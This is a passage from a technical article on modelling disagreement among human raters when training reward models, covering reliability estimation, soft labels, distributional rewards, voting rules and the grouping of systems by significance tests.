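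The policy test has a similar gap. Raj trained a Qwen policy by reinforcement learning and reports that once the policy had drifted far enough from the starting model, performance collapsed with the uncorrected reward but held up with the corrected one. If the correction shrank reward differences, it acted like a stronger penalty for drifting, so a fair comparison would also need to test the uncorrected reward with a stronger penalty.

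### Slope and position in pairwise choices

For choices between two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can include a slope *a*<sub>j</sub> for each rater and a constant *c*<sub>j</sub> for that rater's preference for the first position:

$$\Pr(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\big(a_j\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,] + c_j\, p\big)$$

Here *p* is 1 if A appeared first and −1 if it appeared second. Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's and position has no effect. A rater with a slope of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with a slope of 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a slope of 0 is guessing. A rater with a slope of −1 chooses A 12% of the time, so that rater's choice of A counts as evidence that B is better. Doubling every reward and halving every slope would give the same probabilities, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average slope to 1.

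The position constant comes from statistics on games. In chess, it measures the advantage of playing white. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces it to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) uses a single such constant to score methods for writing detection rules, and also balances the order in which the rules appear.

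Separate constants are useful because some raters may favor the first position and others the second. Leaving them out can also make a rater look insensitive to quality. *OSCAR* (2026), which fits a slope and a position effect for each AI judge, gives the example of a judge whose true slope is 1. As the position effect rises from 0 to 4, the slope estimated without a position term falls from 1 to 0.08. A short calculation also gives 0.08. If the position effect is 4 and the better response has a reward advantage of 1, the judge picks that response 99.3% of the time when it comes first but only 4.7% of the time when it comes second. The average over both orders is 52%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 in a model without a position term.

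This works only if the data separate position from quality. The 5.1-point preference for the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference would correspond to a constant of about −0.10 in the formula above if the responses were equally good. But if stronger models wrote more of the second responses, a possibility that Wang and colleagues raise, the constant would include a real difference in quality. Randomizing the order prevents this, and showing some pairs again with the positions swapped directly measures each rater's bias.

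### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Medical statisticians faced a related problem when several clinicians recorded different facts about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. For choices between A and B, the method works as follows:

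1. Start by treating the majority's answer to each item as probably true.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they answer A when the truth is probably A, and how often when it is probably B.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

One good rater can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

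Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this idea with the Bradley-Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT. Each rater has a reliability η<sub>j</sub>, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. With Δ for the reward of A minus that of B,

$$\Pr(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers A}) = \eta_j\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

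A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5 the rater's choices have no influence, and at 0 the model reverses them. Reliability and the slope describe different kinds of unreliability, which affect the chance of choosing the better response differently.

| Difference in reward | Ordinary rater | Reliability of 0.9 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
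| 8 | Over 99% | 90% | 98% |

A rater with a reliability of 0.9 still chooses the worse response about one time in ten when the difference is obvious, perhaps because they sometimes click without reading. A rater with a slope of 0.5 has trouble with close pairs but rarely misses a large difference.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons by 624 people, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Each person could contribute at most 40 comparisons, and the average was about 20. The researchers checked the resulting order against the known reading levels of the 491 texts. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of text pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry and 66.9% when they took a majority vote on each pair first.

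The method estimated that about half of these people were perfect raters. With so few comparisons each, some were probably lucky, since someone who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 20 comparisons. Crowd-BT does not shrink these estimates. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a more cautious method for clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare questions, a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model that combines information about each annotator across questions to smooth the labels.

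Simulations by Chen and colleagues show what happens when many raters are bad. The figures are shares of pairs in the correct order.

| Raters' average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that all raters are perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five control pairs per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

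When most raters were wrong more often than right, Crowd-BT treated them as reliable and reversed the choices of the accurate raters. Five control pairs per rater were enough to prevent this, even though five answers are far too few to judge any one rater accurately.

### Reliability models in preference training

Reliability estimates like those in Crowd-BT can also be used to weight a policy's training data. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the rater's reliability and the current policy's preference to estimate the probability that each recorded choice is correct. If the policy gives the recorded choice a 20% chance of being the better one, this estimate is 69% for a rater with a reliability of 0.9 but 27% for a rater with a reliability of 0.6. In the second case, training favors the response the rater rejected.

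In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid and Skene's method with three possible answers, A, B and a tie. They drop pairs that come out as ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Both groups tested their methods on MultiPref, whose 227 raters have identifiers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automatic judge.

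| Study | Starting model | Standard DPO | DPO with rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

These gains may not come mainly from knowing who made each choice. In other experiments, Cao and colleagues had no rater identifiers and treated all labels as the work of one person. The win rate for Mistral 7B still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, a larger gain than on MultiPref. Without identifiers, the method can only discount labels to which the policy assigns low probability. The size of the gain also depended on the initial reliability they assumed. A value of 0.9 gave a win rate of 35.5%, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave about 31%.

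Huang and colleagues also changed which pairs they trained on. Their method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally, so part of the gain may come from removing close pairs. It helped less to drop the pairs on which raters said they were least confident, which gave Llama 3 8B a win rate of 36.1%.

Their reliability scores averaged 0.65, and those below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so shrinkage matters here too. Someone who got one of three pairs right would have a raw score of 0.33. Adding ten imaginary judgments of average quality would raise it to 0.58, which better reflects how little the developer knows about that person.

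HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated the first score in every record as coming from one rater, the second score as coming from another, and so on. Their method still improved results on this dataset, and the six artificial raters differed in their average scores and in the size of their preferences. But NVIDIA had asked for additional scores when the first three disagreed, so the later positions probably contain more disputed responses. The differences between the artificial raters may therefore come from the responses they scored.

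### When a minority looks unreliable

All these models infer what counts as correct from the raters' choices, so a consistent minority can look like a group of bad raters. Suppose 80% of raters prefer cautious answers, 20% prefer direct ones, and nobody makes a mistake. On half of the pairs, one answer is better and everyone agrees. On the other half, caution and directness conflict, and the two groups choose opposite answers. If the model takes the majority's choices as true, it counts each minority rater as right 50% of the time, the same as someone clicking at random. Crowd-BT would then ignore all of the minority raters' choices, including those on the pairs where everyone agrees.

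If 80% of the pairs involve the conflict, a minority rater agrees with the majority only 20% of the time. The model then treats each of that rater's choices as evidence for the option they rejected, even when they correctly prefer a working program to a broken one.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this kind of error in a simulation with 150 raters, also divided 80 to 20. Each of the 500 items received five labels, so each rater labelled about 17 items. As the two groups disagreed on more items, the method of Dawid and Skene and four alternatives still recovered the majority's labels but recovered fewer of the minority's. One of the alternatives, MACE, estimates how often each rater is guessing. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.58 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, which allows each group its own correct answers. NUTMEG requires each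 rater's group as input, and it was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority because it had less data for the minority.

Negative slopes carry the same risk. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a slope for each rater along with a reward model for simulated robots, without needing several raters to judge the same pair. Reversing all the rewards and all the slopes leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine which side is right, and the method has to assume that most raters are reliable. In their simulations with a reliable majority, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. A rater who always prefers to see a robot fail to open a door is plainly wrong, but someone who usually disagrees with the majority about a chatbot may just want something else.

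Choices between two responses also make it hard to discover such groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that these choices cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, an even split between A and B could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups hold opposite views.

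Repeated items can help separate a minority view from guessing. In the example with an even mix of pairs, the minority rater and the random clicker both agree with the majority half the time, but the minority rater answers every repeated pair the same way, while the clicker does so for only about half. Control items on which taste plays no part, such as a choice between a working and a broken program, provide a second check. A developer could estimate reliability from these two kinds of item alone and set the minimum slope at zero, so that the model never reverses anyone's choices.

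## Deciding what a disagreement means and how to train on it

A rater who disagrees with four others may be severe or inconsistent, may have misunderstood the instructions, or may hold a different opinion. A model of rater reliability may not distinguish these cases, so a developer who wants to keep real differences of opinion has to test the other explanations before training.

### Four checks in order

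The order matters because each check removes something that would look like a difference of opinion at the next one.

1. Remove differences of offset and scale, preferably with a control task that every rater scored.
2. Repeat some items to see whether raters agree with themselves. Someone who reverses their own verdict may have no settled opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspected of many PRISM ratings.
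3. Ask raters for their reasons, and check whether they read the criterion alike.
4. Treat what remains as disagreement about quality or values.

VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, includes a version of the third check. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how four raters labelled 500 items, explained each label, and then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. A rater who rejects their own explanation on a second reading probably made a mistake. If the rater still accepts it and others find it reasonable, the item probably has more than one defensible label.

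Raters can also differ about whose standard to apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater may apply company policy, another their own view, and a third what they think the public would say, so their scores measure different things.

### One prompt and five raters

MultiPref includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Answer A discusses six factors in 356 words, while answer B says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose five raters score both answers for helpfulness from 0 to 100. They have also done a control task, on which scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and each rater's scores are adjusted to that common scale.

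| Rater | A and B, raw | Mean and standard deviation on the control task | A and B, adjusted | A minus B when repeated, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90, 80 | 80, 10 | 85, 70 | 13 |
| Ben | 80, 60 | 60, 20 | 85, 70 | 17 |
| Chloe | 55, 85 | 70, 15 | 55, 85 | 25 |
| Dev | 60, 70 | 70, 15 | 60, 70 | −8 |
| Eva | 60, 90 | 75, 15 | 55, 85 | −32 |

B wins on the raw scores, by three votes to two and by an average of 77 to 69. The adjustment shows that Ana and Ben hold the same opinion, although their raw scores differed.

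Chloe preferred B by 30 points the first time and A by 25 the second. One reversal is weak evidence against her. If each score has a random error of 20 points, a rater with a true preference of 15 points will score the other answer higher about 30% of the time. The developer can count her as undecided on this prompt and check her other repeated ratings before judging her work.

When asked why, Dev says he took points off A because it was longer than 100 words. That limit applied on his previous project, but it isn't in these instructions. He rescores the answers, giving A 80 and B 65. Eva has read the instructions correctly and gave much the same scores both times. Her disagreement is real, because she thinks nobody wants six headings of advice about a necklace.

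Ana, Ben and Dev now prefer A, Eva prefers B, and Chloe counts as half a vote for each, so A has 70% of the vote. The average adjusted difference is only 2.5 points in favor of A, because Eva's preference is twice as strong as anyone else's.

The developer should ask all five raters for their reasons, not just those in the minority. Ana and Ben, too, could be following a rule from an old project, and questioning only the dissenters would produce agreement whether or not the agreement was justified.

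### How much disagreement is real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had left out. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or a tie. Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements, allowing several per pair.

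| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allows two readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes by raters. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. If raters split over two responses that differ in length, length may be the reason, or one rater may have clicked carelessly. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6) and had no repeated items. Random error could produce splits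 just as often, since four independent raters who are each right 88% of the time will disagree on 40% of pairs.

### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Translation researchers usually try to resolve disagreements between raters. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation*, Ma, Edunov and Auli (2021) had three professional translators score each translation from 1 to 100. If any two scores differed by more than 30 points, the researchers discarded the result and requested a new evaluation. They then standardized each rater's scores.

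A rule like this catches slips, but it can also cause many unnecessary repeat evaluations. If each score has a random error of 20 points, 54% of translations would fail even if the raters had identical opinions. With an error of 10 points, about 9% would fail. Because the rule was applied before the scores were standardized, a severe rater and a lenient one could also trigger it without disagreeing about the translation. And if a translation does divide opinion, repeating the evaluation until three scores fall close together hides the disagreement.

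*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for keeping disagreement when a model outputs probabilities. It argues that such a model should learn from the distribution of votes, because this estimates the true probabilities better than any single vote. If 30% of users would prefer the short answer about the necklace, the label "A is better" is the wrong target, however carefully the developer chose it.

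It is fair to assume a single right answer when something other than the raters can settle the question, such as a test that runs the code or a source text that shows a number was mistranslated, or when raters change their minds after seeing the evidence. Much of translation meets these conditions, but some doesn't. In the WMT25 Serbian ratings, everyone could see that the alphabet was wrong, but no further evidence would settle how many points to deduct. Chatbot data mix both kinds of question, often in one response, which is a reason to collect separate scores for accuracy and style.

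### Five ways to train on a 70–30 split

Let *c* be the share of votes for A, here 0.7, and let Δ be A's reward minus B's. A developer can use this vote in five ways.

| Method | Loss for this pair | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | −log σ(Δ) | A is better, by as much as possible |
| Dropping contested pairs | None | Nothing from this pair |
| Soft label | −*c* log σ(Δ) − (1 − *c*) log σ(−Δ) | A difference of 0.85 |
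| Distribution of rewards | Same as the soft label, with a probability that also depends on the spread of each reward | An average and a spread for each answer |
| Reward for each rater or group | −log σ(Δ<sub>j</sub>) for each rater *j* who chose A, and −log σ(−Δ<sub>j</sub>) for each who chose B | A is better for Ana, B is better for Eva |

With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two rewards grows, so this pair pushes them apart as strongly as a unanimous one. Dropping the pair avoids this, but doesn't teach the model that such pairs are contested, and it may later score similar responses with confidence. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, whose training data included the filtered HelpSteer2, gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the average was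 still 76%.

Soft labels limit the gap between two responses' rewards, but a single number can't show why the gap is small. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking this gap.

#### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, have the model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response. If the rewards follow normal distributions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

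$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

For a 70% preference, the fraction must equal 0.52. A controversial answer should get a large *s*. In another version, the model predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent two separate groups of opinion.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some pairs are labeled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which. They measured how much of the variation in reward depended on the response rather than on something hidden from the model. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but 53% when they combined the two. The method had therefore detected that people were judging by different standards.

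Predicting the spread improved the reward model's choices only when Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to score responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did so 30.5% and 32.1% of the time when each response was scored by the mean of its predicted distribution. When each response was scored by the lowest 1% of that distribution instead, the figures fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was about 2 points below that of the ordinary model. Scoring by the lowest 1% gives the harshest view nearly a veto, which makes sense for dangerous requests but would favor inoffensive answers to a question about necklaces.

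Pairwise votes alone can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each response, recording whether it is better than a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 2. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how those models score.

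#### Predicting each rater

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a new comment. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women with given backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws a matching jury from the dataset, averages its members' predicted ratings, and reports the median of those averages across juries.

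The model's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined ratings. Some of this gain was inevitable, because the second model predicts the same rating for everyone. But modelling individuals also reduced the error in predicting the combined rating, from 0.41 to 0.27. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

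The method needs rater identifiers and enough ratings from each person. It also leaves the hardest decision to whoever selects the jury, although Gordon and colleagues would reply that people who use a majority vote also select a jury without noticing it.

### Results of comparing the methods

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B on the same data with different methods. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual votes where the model gave the preferred response the higher reward. Detection is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than one that raters agreed on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

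| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy, detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 66.3%, 0.46 | 68.3%, 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8%, 0.44 | 67.8%, 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, from choices only | 53.3%, 0.55 | 57.4%, 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, from strength of preference | 66.4%, 0.62 | 68.4%, 0.58 |
| Probabilities for scores of 1 to 5 | Not applicable | 65.9%, 0.65 |

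Training on every vote separately has the same effect as training on a soft label, since the losses for 70 votes one way and 30 the other add up to the soft-label loss. This training made the model less confident on both contested and uncontested pairs and didn't help it distinguish between them. With 500 test pairs, the small differences in accuracy could be chance.

The fourth method did better than the third because it used more of what raters recorded. It treats a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Two strong votes in opposite directions therefore imply a large spread, while two ties imply a small one. The fixed cutoffs also set the unit of reward. Even so, a detection score of 0.65 is too low for a developer to rely on the model to find contested pairs.

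Soft labels look better than majority labels in a study of image classification. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained classifiers on images that many people had labelled, then measured how well the predictions matched the distribution of human labels. The loss, where lower is better, was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.51 with soft labels. Picking one person's vote at random for each image on every pass through the data also gave 0.51, as expected, because its training loss is on average the same as that of soft labels. With only five votes per image, random picking did slightly better than soft labels, at 0.56 against 0.59.

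This last result may not carry over to reward models, even though preference datasets also have few votes per item. The image classifiers trained for 200 passes through the data, but developers often train reward models for only one or two. A reward model would then train on only one or two of each item's votes.

The most direct comparison of soft labels with individual predictions comes from the 2025 shared task on learning with disagreements (LeWiDi), which Leonardelli and colleagues organized. Fifteen teams predicted human labels for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical relations between sentences. They predicted the distribution of labels in one part of the task and each rater's label in the other. The three best systems in the first part all predicted the individual raters' labels and then added them up. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier labels helped a lot,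 while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Some smaller systems benefited from such details, especially nationality and ethnicity.

How well this worked depended on the data. For irony, with 506 raters, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. For paraphrases, the same four people rated all 500 items, and the best system's average error was 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the simple guess. The leading systems for paraphrases also used the raters' written explanations, which a reward model won't have for a new response. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new person's ratings.

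### Ten votes on 5,000 prompts or one vote on 50,000

A judge that predicts the split of opinion needs either many votes per prompt or a way to learn from single votes. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using 50,000 votes for each. They trained one set of judges on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and another on 50,000 prompts with one vote each.

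With ten votes, the target was the share that preferred response B, and the judge learned to write that number. With one vote, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The judge wrote a probability *p* that B is better and received a reward that depended on the vote *v*, which is 1 for B and 0 for A:

$$R = 1-(p-v)^2$$

If 70% of people prefer B, an answer of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for an answer of 0.5 and 0.70 for an answer of 1. The judge therefore scores best by giving the true share, even though it never gets more than one vote per prompt.

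| Result | Ten votes on 5,000 prompts | One vote on 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the predicted share, Gemma 2 9B | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| Squared error in the predicted share, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.114 | 0.089 |
| Agreement with the majority, Gemma 2 9B | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Same verdict after swapping the responses, Gemma 2 9B | 83.8% | 89.3% |

Li and colleagues attribute the better results with single votes to the larger variety of prompts. That may be right, but the two sets of judges were also trained differently. The method used with ten votes trains the judge to reproduce the digits of the target, so if the target is 0.7, writing 0.1 can be penalized no more than writing 0.8. The reward used with single votes depends on how far the judge's answer is from the target. Rescaling the untrained Gemma judge's confidence gave an error of 0.084, also lower than training on ten votes.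 A fair test of the budget question would use the same reward for both datasets.

The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona each time, rather than from people, whose opinions may split differently. On a separate test with three human experts per item, the judges trained on single votes matched the majority about 73% of the time. The judges trained on ten votes matched it 69 to 70% of the time, or about 72% if they wrote out their reasoning first.

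For a developer with a fixed budget, the study supports spreading most votes over many prompts, but the four checks still need a smaller set of prompts judged by several raters, with some repeats.

### The voting rule inside the loss

Combining raters' preferences into one reward is a form of voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the voting rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. In their example, 23 people rank three options, which could be chatbot responses.

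| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three respected voting rules give different winners. The Borda count adds up each response's wins across all pairwise comparisons, so C wins with 25, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

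A developer who trains on these comparisons has already chosen a rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count if every pair is compared equally often, so C would get the highest reward. But adding a near-copy of one response can change the Borda ranking of the others, and chatbots often produce near-copies. Suppose the developer adds a slightly worse copy of A, which all 23 people rank just below the original. A gains 23 wins over its copy and moves from last place to first, with 43 wins to C's 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

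Training on scores with squared error instead follows the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users score an answer 60 with the grant information and 65 without it, while the other 20% score it 95 and 20. The answer with the information loses the vote 80 to 20 but has the higher average score, 67 to 56. No method can reliably recover such averages from choices alone, because choices don't record how much each person cares. They also warn that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

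Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater scores it honestly, the average is 5, but a score of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 that rater wants. The median is 6 either way. Per-rater standardization reduces the influence of someone who exaggerates on every item, but not of someone who exaggerates only on the few items they care about.

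### When standardizing is legitimate

Whether a developer may adjust a rater's score depends on why the rater's judgment counts. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with the authority to make decisions that the designers agree to accept.

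Examples of all three exist. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they chose raters who agreed with them. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classifies as evidence. Jury learning is an example of authority because it matters who the jurors are, not only whether they are right.

These roles lead to different answers about standardization.

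| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | Adjustments that fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Any that bring scores closer to the designers' own |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Those that improve accuracy on items with known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | Those that correct how people use the scale, but not their opinions |
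| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won a disputed election? | Those that follow the same published rule for everyone |

If raters stand in for the designers, a rater who scores more severely than the designers would is making an error, and the designers can correct the scores or overrule them. Removing a rater who often disagrees is also reasonable. If raters judge facts, adjusting their scores corrects a measurement error, and the developer can test whether the adjustment works.

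Ordinary z-scores are hardest to justify when the aim is to measure a community's views. Suppose 60% of people give borderline requests an average harm score of 70, and the other 40% give them an average of 40. The community's average is 58. Standardization makes both groups average zero. The reward model can still learn which requests people consider more harmful, but not how harmful they consider the requests overall. A developer needs to know this to decide when the chatbot should refuse.

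A better correction uses items that raters should agree on, like the plainly harmful and harmless requests in PluriHarms. If both groups score those alike, the 30-point gap on borderline requests reflects a difference of opinion, and the developer should leave it in. If one group also scores the plainly harmless requests 30 points higher, the gap probably comes from how its members use the scale.

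If raters have authority, standardization can give each person similar influence, much as an election limits everyone to one ballot. It also satisfies the social choice condition called anonymity, because the result would be the same if two raters exchanged all their scores. Giving selected experts extra weight would violate that condition. But raters have such authority in few projects. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative group and designers who consent to be bound by the result, and paid crowdworkers who happened to sign up don't meet the first condition.

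High agreement between raters is a good sign when they are checking facts or imitating the designers. When they are meant to represent a varied public, filtering the data until kappa rises works against that purpose. Coyne also warns against selecting raters who agree with the company and then presenting their ratings as the public's judgment, because responsibility for harmful outputs then seems to shift to raters who didn't really make the decisions.

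Most projects need more than one of these roles, so Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining scores. For the necklace prompt, a company could settle Eva's objection without a vote by deciding how long answers should be, but it could not settle a question about the metals' melting points that way.

Conitzer and colleagues warn that a developer could use any of these corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. In the example with five raters, the checks turned a majority for B into a majority for A, which would have pleased a developer who wanted longer answers. If the developer decided on the checks before seeing the votes and kept the raw scores, others could judge whether the change was justified.

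## Grouping systems and reward models by statistical significance

WMT tests every pair of systems and groups those that don't differ significantly, such as the two that shared third and fourth place for Estonian. Developers can compare trained policies and reward models in the same way, but the method doesn't work for choosing which preference pairs to train on.

### How the signed-rank test works

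WMT25 used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems on the segments that both translated.

| Segment | A | B | A minus B | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 83 | 80 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | −5 | 2 |
| 4 | 88 | 68 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 76 | 68 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 5 |

The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring which system won, and then, for each system, adds up the ranks of the segments it won. A gets 19 and B gets 2. If the systems were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor B as A, so all 64 patterns of wins would be equally likely. In six of them, one system gets a total of 2 or less. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this lopsided between equal systems, is 6/64, or 9.4%. WMT's limit is 5%, so the difference isn't significant, although A's average is 8.8 points higher. If A had won the third segment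 by 5 points, the p-value would be 2/64, or 3.1%.

### Rank ranges and clusters

Kocmi and colleagues turned these tests into a ranking as follows:

1. Average each entry's segment scores and sort the entries from highest to lowest.
2. Run the signed-rank test on every pair of entries. A difference is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.
3. Give each entry a rank range. Start at its own position and move up the list until an entry differs significantly from it, then do the same going down. The range covers the positions in between.
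4. Draw a line between two neighbouring entries wherever no range extends across it. The groups between the lines are the clusters.

In symbols, the range of the entry in position *i* runs from

$$1+\max\{j<i : j \text{ differs significantly from } i\} \quad\text{to}\quad \min\{j>i : j \text{ differs significantly from } i\}-1$$

If no entry above it differs significantly, the range starts at 1, and if none below it does, the range ends at the last position. The top 15 of the 20 entries for English to Czech came out like this:

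| Entry | Average | Rank range | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 1–1 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 2–2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.1 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Human translation | 84.5 | 3–4 | 3 |
| CommandA-WMT | 82.6 | 5–6 | 4 |
| Wenyiil | 82.4 | 5–6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8 | 7–9 | 5 |
| Mistral-Medium | 80.4 | 7–9 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 79.6 | 7–10 | 5 |
| UvA-MT | 78.6 | 9–11 | 5 |
| Algharb | 76.7 | 10–14 | 5 |
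| CommandA | 76.4 | 11–14 | 5 |
| Yolu | 75.6 | 11–15 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6 | 11–15 | 5 |
| GemTrans | 73.2 | 13–15 | 5 |

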